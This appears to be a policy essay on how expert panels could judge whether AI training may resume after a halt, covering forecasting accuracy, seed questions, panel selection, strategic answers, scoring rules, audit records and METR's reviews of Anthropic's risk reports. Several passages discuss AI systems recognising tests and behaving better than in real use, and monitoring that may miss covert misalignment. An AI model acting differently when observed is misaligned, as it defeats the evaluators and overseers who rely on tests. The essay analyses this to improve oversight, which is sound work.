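In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
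|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the domain experts did better on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the results together would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the evidence may be closer to that from a single question, which favours the experts by only about 2 or 4 to 1, depending on the question.

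Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much better than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. These rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a panel's organisers could score a trend line as if it were another expert, since the seed questions provide little evidence of expertise if nobody beats it.

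The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* were further off. The study asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The study reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. This was so soon that both groups had probably misjudged how capable AI already was, as well as how fast it was improving.

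In Active Site's trial, people made the opposite mistake and overestimated AI.

| Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the 30 biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Ten of the 15 people with the best scores over 12 questions were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner.

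Seed questions based on benchmarks would tend to give more weight to experts who expect rapid progress, while those based on laboratory trials would tend to favour experts who doubt that benchmark scores matter much in practice. These two groups may also disagree about the risk of a catastrophe, so whoever chooses the seed questions could shift the panel's overall judgement without changing any answers. The organisers should fix the mix of questions before they know who will sit on the panel.

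LEAP's forecasts have begun to resolve too. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Developers have released stronger models since, so both medians will probably prove too low.

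### From seeds to the target question

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The results of the 2022 tournament seem to support this warning, since the correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks was close to zero.

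This shows that accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same views, so weighting them by accuracy would probably have changed the combined estimate little. It doesn't show that short-term skill fails to carry over, since nobody knows the right answers for 2100. The accuracy scores also mixed AI with unrelated subjects, and seed questions about AI alone might show a stronger link between accuracy and forecasters' views. In the survey about Active Site's trial, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% for all 77 people and 0.18% for the 15 most accurate. That difference would matter to a government with a limit of 0.2%, but not to one with a limit of 1%.

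AI experts face a difficulty that the ice-sheet experts did not, because an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Experts could then become good at predicting test results while remaining wrong about real use. The question about system D is meant to catch this by having experts estimate how far behaviour in real use departs from behaviour in tests. Even so, a system that misbehaves only in some rare situation could look safe both in the tests and in 100,000 ordinary tasks.

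Seed questions about AI also go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Understanding why the 2025 agents failed at nearly every project may not help an expert much with agents that succeed at two in five. Developers launched four new frontier models while Active Site ran its trial. A METR researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January forecasts of AI's programming ability in 2026 already felt much too conservative in February.

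During a halt, seed questions would go out of date more slowly because the most capable systems would change less from month to month, and analysts would have time to build up a set of them. But a halt would also rule out the most relevant kind of seed question, forecasts of how the next, larger system will behave.

Analysts could imitate that forecast with existing systems. They would run a new, unpublished test on several systems, show the experts the results for the smaller ones, and ask them to predict the result for one trained with ten times as much computation. If the target question concerns a tenfold increase in the training limit, the experts would be making a similar leap. They might do badly, since on one benchmark Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels made their largest errors when the hidden system was better than any they had seen. It would be useful to know how well the experts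 do before relying on their verdict.

### Using seeds only to catch overconfidence

Supporters of the classical model can reply that seed questions don't have to resemble the target so closely, because they are mainly there to expose experts whose ranges are too narrow. Someone who is very overconfident about next month's test results probably won't be suitably cautious about 2036. Cooke and colleagues' experiment with scrambled panels supports this reply by showing that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least within one study.

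The reply is weaker if the seeds are closely related. Suppose ten seeds all depend so heavily on the speed of AI progress that the ten true values always fall in the same interval of an expert's distributions. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would then miss all ten questions one time in ten, and would never get a calibration score above about 0.001. Real seeds won't be that closely related, but the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament suggest that the problem is serious. Mixing questions about test scores with questions about trials, red-team results and replications would reduce it.

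Seed questions about quantities also don't test whether an expert can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and the decision may depend on that difference. Testing this directly would take hundreds of yes-or-no questions. If an expert assigns a probability of 0.1% to events that happen 1% of the time, the analyst would need about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one happen.

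A more modest option is to exclude experts who score below a floor fixed in advance and weight the rest equally. In the 33 professional studies, a floor of 0.0001 would have removed about a third of the experts. Equal weighting gives up some of the possible gain from performance weighting, but it prevents small differences between scores, which may be mostly luck, from deciding who has the most influence.

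### Breaking the target into nearer questions

Test questions also come closer to the target question if the panel splits the target into steps, some of which researchers can observe soon. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The experts' median probability that AI progress would speed up at least threefold before 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would reach that level, which a test could settle.

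The later steps went less well. The pilot also asked about four extreme outcomes for society, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained when the forecasts assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI research. The sample was tiny, but the results suggest that a panel could agree on the pace of AI research and still disagree more than 30-fold about the probability of extreme outcomes.

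Organisers should look for short-run questions on which worried and unworried experts expect different results. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about existential risk but gave similar answers to many short-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions could not show which group was right.

Experts may not stick to their conditional forecasts once the condition is met. In the biological risk study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI then matched them, but when the institute later asked the 77 forecasters of Active Site's trial about a similar event in 2028, the median was still 0.3%. These were different panels, and the second may have had good reason to think the test less important. But a government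 that had written the 1.5% into a decision rule would have been relying on a figure that a later panel did not share.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking single steps of a risk model against trials, and recording each assumption so that someone notices when it goes out of date. A panel can then use a trial's results both to score the experts and to inform them. Of the 65 people who answered again after Parry and colleagues revealed Active Site's results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Experts on a panel could likewise commit to their seed answers before they see the results, and answer the target question afterwards.

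## Panel selection, interested experts and what an auditor can check

Seed questions can expose overconfidence only in experts who are already on the panel, and the choice of members can determine the verdict before anyone answers. Suppose governments will tolerate a risk of at most 1% from resuming training. In a field of 30 specialists, 20 put the risk at 0.5% and ten put it at 5%, so the average is 2%. A panel of ten that included one of the more worried specialists would average 0.95% and clear training, but a panel with two would average 1.4% and would not. An organiser who wants training to resume could therefore get that result by including only one worried specialist, and could probably defend each choice of member separately.

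### How organisers choose a panel

Elicitation studies often choose their panels by peer nomination. The organisers take some names from the research literature, ask those people who else knows the subject, and repeat this until few new names come up. They invite the people named most often and record who declined, so an outsider can retrace how each member was chosen. But people tend to nominate their colleagues, so a close-knit group can fill the list of nominees with its own members.

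Quotas for disciplines, countries or employers limit this. A lottery among the nominees goes further, because it takes the final choice away from the organisers. In the field of 30, a random panel of ten would still have at most one worried member about 6% of the time. Drawing separately from the two camps would prevent that, but the organisers would first have to sort people into camps by their public statements.

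Most panels require members to disclose their employers, shares, grants and consulting work. Disclosure helps readers see where to look for bias, but it doesn't change anyone's answer. Before they see the names, the organisers need to set out in writing which interests disqualify a person and which they will only publish.

A rule excluding experts with a stake in the decision is hard to write for AI. Many of the people who know frontier systems best work for the developers, and may hold shares whose value depends on when training restarts. Excluding them would deprive the panel of knowledge that nobody else has. Others may benefit from a longer halt. A safety researcher might lose funding if the panel found the danger small, and a developer that was ahead when the halt began might be happy for it to continue.

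More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 request for tools to slow development, and other researchers have ridiculed the idea of an AI catastrophe. Experts in either group would lose face by giving an answer that contradicts their public position. But excluding everyone who has expressed a view would leave mostly people who have thought little about the question or kept quiet. It seems better to balance opinions on the panel and exclude people with financial interests.

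The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, lets knowledgeable people with a conflict of interest attend as "invited specialists". They can answer questions but take no part in the evaluation. Resource experts have a similar role in SSHAC's earthquake studies. A developer's engineers could explain to an AI panel how their monitoring works, then leave before the members give probabilities. They would still influence what the panel hears, so someone independent needs access to the same records.

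### The UN panel's rules

The United Nations faced these choices when it set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research and has no power over training. A March 2025 draft required experts to disclose their interests but did not define a precise role for industry. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended keeping people with current ties to industry or government off the main committee. The General Assembly adopted the final rules in August 2025.

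| | March 2025 draft | Morse and colleagues | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20 | 15–20, plus four working groups | 40 |
| Who chooses them | Secretary-General | Secretary-General proposes, a council of 40 states approves | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints |
| Industry ties | Members disclose them | None on the main committee, up to three people per working group | Members disclose them |

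Morse and colleagues proposed excluding current employees and well-paid consultants, but not former employees. Their footnote doesn't mention shares, so someone who left a developer last month and kept the stock might still qualify. An AI panel would need to exclude such people too.

The adopted rules allow at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation. This spreads membership across many countries, but it also means that at most four of the panel's 40 members can be American or Chinese, although developers in those two countries train nearly all of the most capable systems. The United States voted against the first list of members in February 2026, so a balanced panel doesn't automatically have the trust of the governments whose companies it would affect.

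Morse and colleagues would let the council of states change the wording of the panel's annual report by a two-thirds vote. This may be tolerable for a survey of research, but in a readiness determination it would let governments change the experts' figure from 1.2% to 0.9%. They also propose letting a state add a dissenting footnote, which would leave the figure intact.

### How one expert can change the verdict

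Even a well-chosen panel may include someone who answers strategically. Suppose training may resume if the mean risk estimate of ten equally weighted experts is below 1%. All ten believe the risk is 0.9%, so honest answers would allow training to resume. But one expert wants the halt to continue and says 3%, which raises the mean to 1.11% and keeps the halt in place. An auditor could not tell from the record that this answer was strategic, because 3% is a respectable opinion.

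Forcing a restart is harder than blocking one, because an expert who believes the risk is 1.2% can lower their answer by only 1.2 percentage points but can raise it by almost 99. If all ten experts believe the risk is 1.2% and one answers zero, the mean falls only to 1.08%. Two experts would have to answer zero to bring it below the limit, to 0.96%. A single expert who answers 10% or more blocks resumption whatever the other nine say.

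The mean therefore gives every member a veto over restarting, which governments may accept if they fear a premature restart more than a needlessly long halt. It protects less well against a premature restart when one expert is much more worried than the rest. Nine answers of 0.5% and one of 8% have a mean of 1.25%. If the worried expert is pressured into saying 5%, the mean falls to 0.95% and training resumes. A company that wanted a restart would do best to pressure that expert or keep them off the panel.

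With other pooling rules, a different number of experts would have to misreport to change the result. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the other eight.

| Rule | To block, when all ten believe 0.9% | To permit, when all ten believe 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1 |

The median looks by far the safest, but this is partly because the experts in the example start out unanimous. If five experts instead say 0.8% and five say 1.1%, the median is 0.95%, and one of the lower five can block resumption by moving to 1.1%. Trimming, like the median, also reduces the influence of a sincere warning.

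Performance weights can make manipulation easier. Suppose one of the ten experts has 40% of the weight and the others share the rest. If everyone believes 1.2%, that expert can lower the pooled figure to 0.72% by saying zero. If everyone believes 0.9%, the same expert can block resumption by saying 1.2%, which no auditor would find odd. In the studies where one expert received all the weight, that person's answer alone determined the result.

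Good scores on the seed questions don't rule out bias, because an expert can be honest on those and still slant the target answers. Hiding the seed questions among the target questions doesn't help much, since any expert will recognise the question about 10,000 deaths. Organisers can at least collect the target answers before anyone knows how much weight each expert will get, but then the experts can't learn from their seed results first.

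Asking experts for the probability of each step as well as the total risk provides a partial check. Someone who gives three successive steps probabilities of 20%, 30% and 25% has implied a risk of 1.5%, and would have to explain a total of 0.9%. But an expert who plans ahead can understate each step slightly, giving 17%, 25% and 21%, so that the steps multiply to about 0.9% and agree with the total.

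### Paying experts for accuracy

Governments could try to reward accuracy on the target question itself. For a rare event, the reward would have to be enormous. Suppose an expert pays a fine equal to $1 million times the squared error of the forecast. Someone who believes 1.5% but says 0.9% raises their expected fine by

$1,000,000 × (0.015 − 0.009)² = $36.

Almost any financial interest in a restart is worth more than that. The large fines would also come due only after a catastrophe, when there may be nobody left to collect them.

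The forecast also affects which outcome people observe. If the halt continues, nobody learns what resuming would have done, so an expert who exaggerated the risk can't lose points for it. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this problem can reward misreporting even when experts care only about their scores. They analysed a decision-maker who asks how likely each option is to succeed, picks the one with the highest probability, and scores the forecast for that option.

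Suppose an expert believes that one option has a 60% chance of success and another has a 10% chance. If the expert answers honestly, the decision-maker picks the better option, and the expert's expected squared error is 0.24. If the expert instead claims that the better option has only a 5% chance, the decision-maker picks the other one, which will probably fail, and the expected error drops to 0.09. The expert scores better by steering the decision towards the worse option because its outcome is easier to predict.

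Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically avoids this problem. They found asymmetric rules that work for a single expert, but proved that in a market with several forecasters, someone can always profit by exaggerating the prospects of a worse option. Yiling Chen and colleagues later showed that forecasters have an incentive to be honest if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being picked at random. For a halt, this would mean that governments occasionally had to restart training by lottery after the panel had called it dangerous, which no responsible government would agree to.

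Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked in 2020 which payments would lead an expert to recommend the best option and state its value honestly. They found that the payment must rise in a straight line with how well things turn out for the decision-maker, as if the expert owned shares in the result. One such scheme pays

v × u − v²/2,

where v is the value that the expert predicts for the recommended option, from 0 to 1, and u is the value it turns out to have. If continuing the halt is really worth 0.8 on average and resuming 0.6, an honest expert who recommends the halt can expect 0.32. Recommending a restart brings at most 0.18.

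The scheme stops working if a restart would bring the expert an outside gain larger than the difference, 0.14. Both papers assume that experts have no outside stake in the decision, but a panel on AI training can't assume this. Because the payments would have to outweigh each member's private interests, which few members would disclose fully, selecting members carefully matters more than designing a clever scoring rule.

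### The audit trail

An auditor can't read the experts' minds but can check nearly everything else, provided that the organisers keep the material.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Nominations, refusals and declared interests | Recompute the result without members who have a given interest |
| Dated protocol | Confirm that the questions, pooling rule and limit came before the answers |
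| Evidence pack | See what the experts knew and what the organisers left out |
| Seed questions and true values | Rescore every expert and look for seeds that favour one camp |
| Individual answers from each round | Recalculate the verdict, leaving out one expert at a time |
| Written reasons | Find misread questions and unexplained changes |
| Code | Rerun the whole calculation |
| Log of amendments | See who changed what, and whether they had already seen the answers |

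Dates are easy to fake, so the organisers should publish a hash of each file when they finish it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing any letter of the file changes the string. Anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original by recalculating the hash. For an answer as short as "0.9%", the organisers have to add some random text to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every likely answer until one matched.

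A panel's work can be perfectly documented and its answer still wrong. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have approved Livermore's original earthquake study, although researchers later used its record to find the badly designed question. Later events may not reveal a mistake either. If a panel put the risk at 0.9% and it was really 5%, training would still go ahead without a catastrophe 19 times out of 20, and most people would conclude that the panel had been right.

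### Names, codes and candour

An employee of an AI developer who thinks the next system is dangerous may not want to say so under their own name. Analysts who use the classical model therefore tend to publish answers under code numbers, such as "Expert 7: 2%", and only reviewers who can match the numbers to names can ask Expert 7 for an explanation.

If the answers are published under codes instead of names, the public can't tell whether members with shares in a developer gave lower answers than the rest. The organisers could attach a broad category to each code, such as "works for a developer" or "no declared interest", but a category with only one member would identify that person. Requiring at least three people per category would help, though some categories might have to be merged. Written reasons can also identify people, because experts tend to cite their own experiments. The organisers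 could paraphrase the reasons, but they could then distort them, so a reviewer should compare the paraphrases with the originals.

Publishing coded answers can also help a company check that an expert it bribed answered as agreed, a problem election officials know from vote-buying. The company could pay the expert to answer exactly 0.8137% and look for that number in the published list. Requiring everyone to choose from a fixed set of values, such as 0.5%, 0.7%, 1% and 1.5%, makes it much harder to identify an expert's answer this way and still lets an auditor reproduce the mean exactly.

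Identifying panel members by code seems a reasonable compromise if the key eventually becomes public, perhaps after ten years. This would give members some protection from their current employers and some reason to consider how their answers will look later. Experts who expect to be proved right might welcome the disclosure.

### METR's reviews as a test of confidential evidence

A panel would also need to see evidence developers are unwilling to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Its alternative to full publication is to let outside evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how well this has worked so far.

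*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists a limitation, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The METR reviewers saw only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

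Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

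In a decision about resuming training, the reason for a risk rating matters more than the rating itself. A system that is safe because it can't do much is no longer protected by that limit once training makes it more capable, which is the purpose of resuming. A panel that recorded only "low risk" would leave out that reason. The review also shows that confidential evidence can raise an outsider's concern as well as lower it, though readers can't examine the examples themselves.

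Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback without altering any conclusion. It is reassuring that such a critical review appeared. Still, an AI panel shouldn't accept a veto from anyone, because readers never see vetoed reviews and so can't tell how favourable the published ones are by comparison.

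An auditor can also agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. The reviewers found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Evidence from elsewhere persuaded them that the risk was very low, but they wrote that they would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Governments should decide in advance whether a developer passes in such a case. It would be odd to restart training because a developer was right for reasons it hadn't given.

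Redactions are less damaging when the evaluator can say where they are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of four companies, opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, most of the key evidence was missing, so METR added a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

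Structured elicitation could have helped here. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If each evaluator had recorded quantiles, METR could probably have published them in coded form without revealing trade secrets. Readers still couldn't have checked the evidence, but they would have known how far the people who saw it disagreed.

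Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's published criticism suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. It is impossible to say whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher, and few distant reviewers have the expertise.

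In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that outsiders should have to depend on evaluators as little as possible. They would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could read the evidence and judge the difficult scientific questions themselves. This would also let them tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra concedes that METR falls short of this. For its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

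### Records that rival states could trust

Two rival governments would have more to hide from each other than Anthropic has from its competitors, and Finke already expects states to see an expert council as a limit on their sovereignty. The two governments could share control of the procedure fairly easily. Each could nominate experts, strike some names from the other's list, write half of the seed questions, and run the code on its own computers.

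They could also convene separate panels under the same protocol and resume only if both put the risk below the limit. A government that wanted a restart could then pack only its own panel. One that wanted to prolong the halt could pack its panel too, though it could have refused to resume anyway, and with a panel it would have to put its experts' reasons on record. However, two honest panels are less likely to both approve training than one is to approve it alone, since either may slightly overestimate the risk.

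Sharing the evidence is harder. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. The public might get the coded answers and a list of redactions, while inspectors from both states would see the test results and only a few people would see the systems themselves. A government may refuse even this arrangement if the details would help its rival build a better system.

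Arms control offers a partial precedent. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the classified design. The equipment took detailed measurements but displayed only whether the container had passed. Inspectors might similarly run an agreed test on a rival's AI system inside a sealed computer that released only the score. Both sides would have to trust the computer and have a way to confirm that the system inside was the one the developer meant to use. The plutonium equipment never went into routine use, so the precedent is not very encouraging.

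A simpler safeguard is to ask the experts twice, once after they read the evidence both states can see and again after they read the confidential material. Suppose their mean estimate is 3% the first time and 0.8% the second. The rival government would know that the case for resuming depended on documents it hadn't read, and could insist on seeing them before agreeing. If both estimates were below 1%, the secrecy would matter much less.
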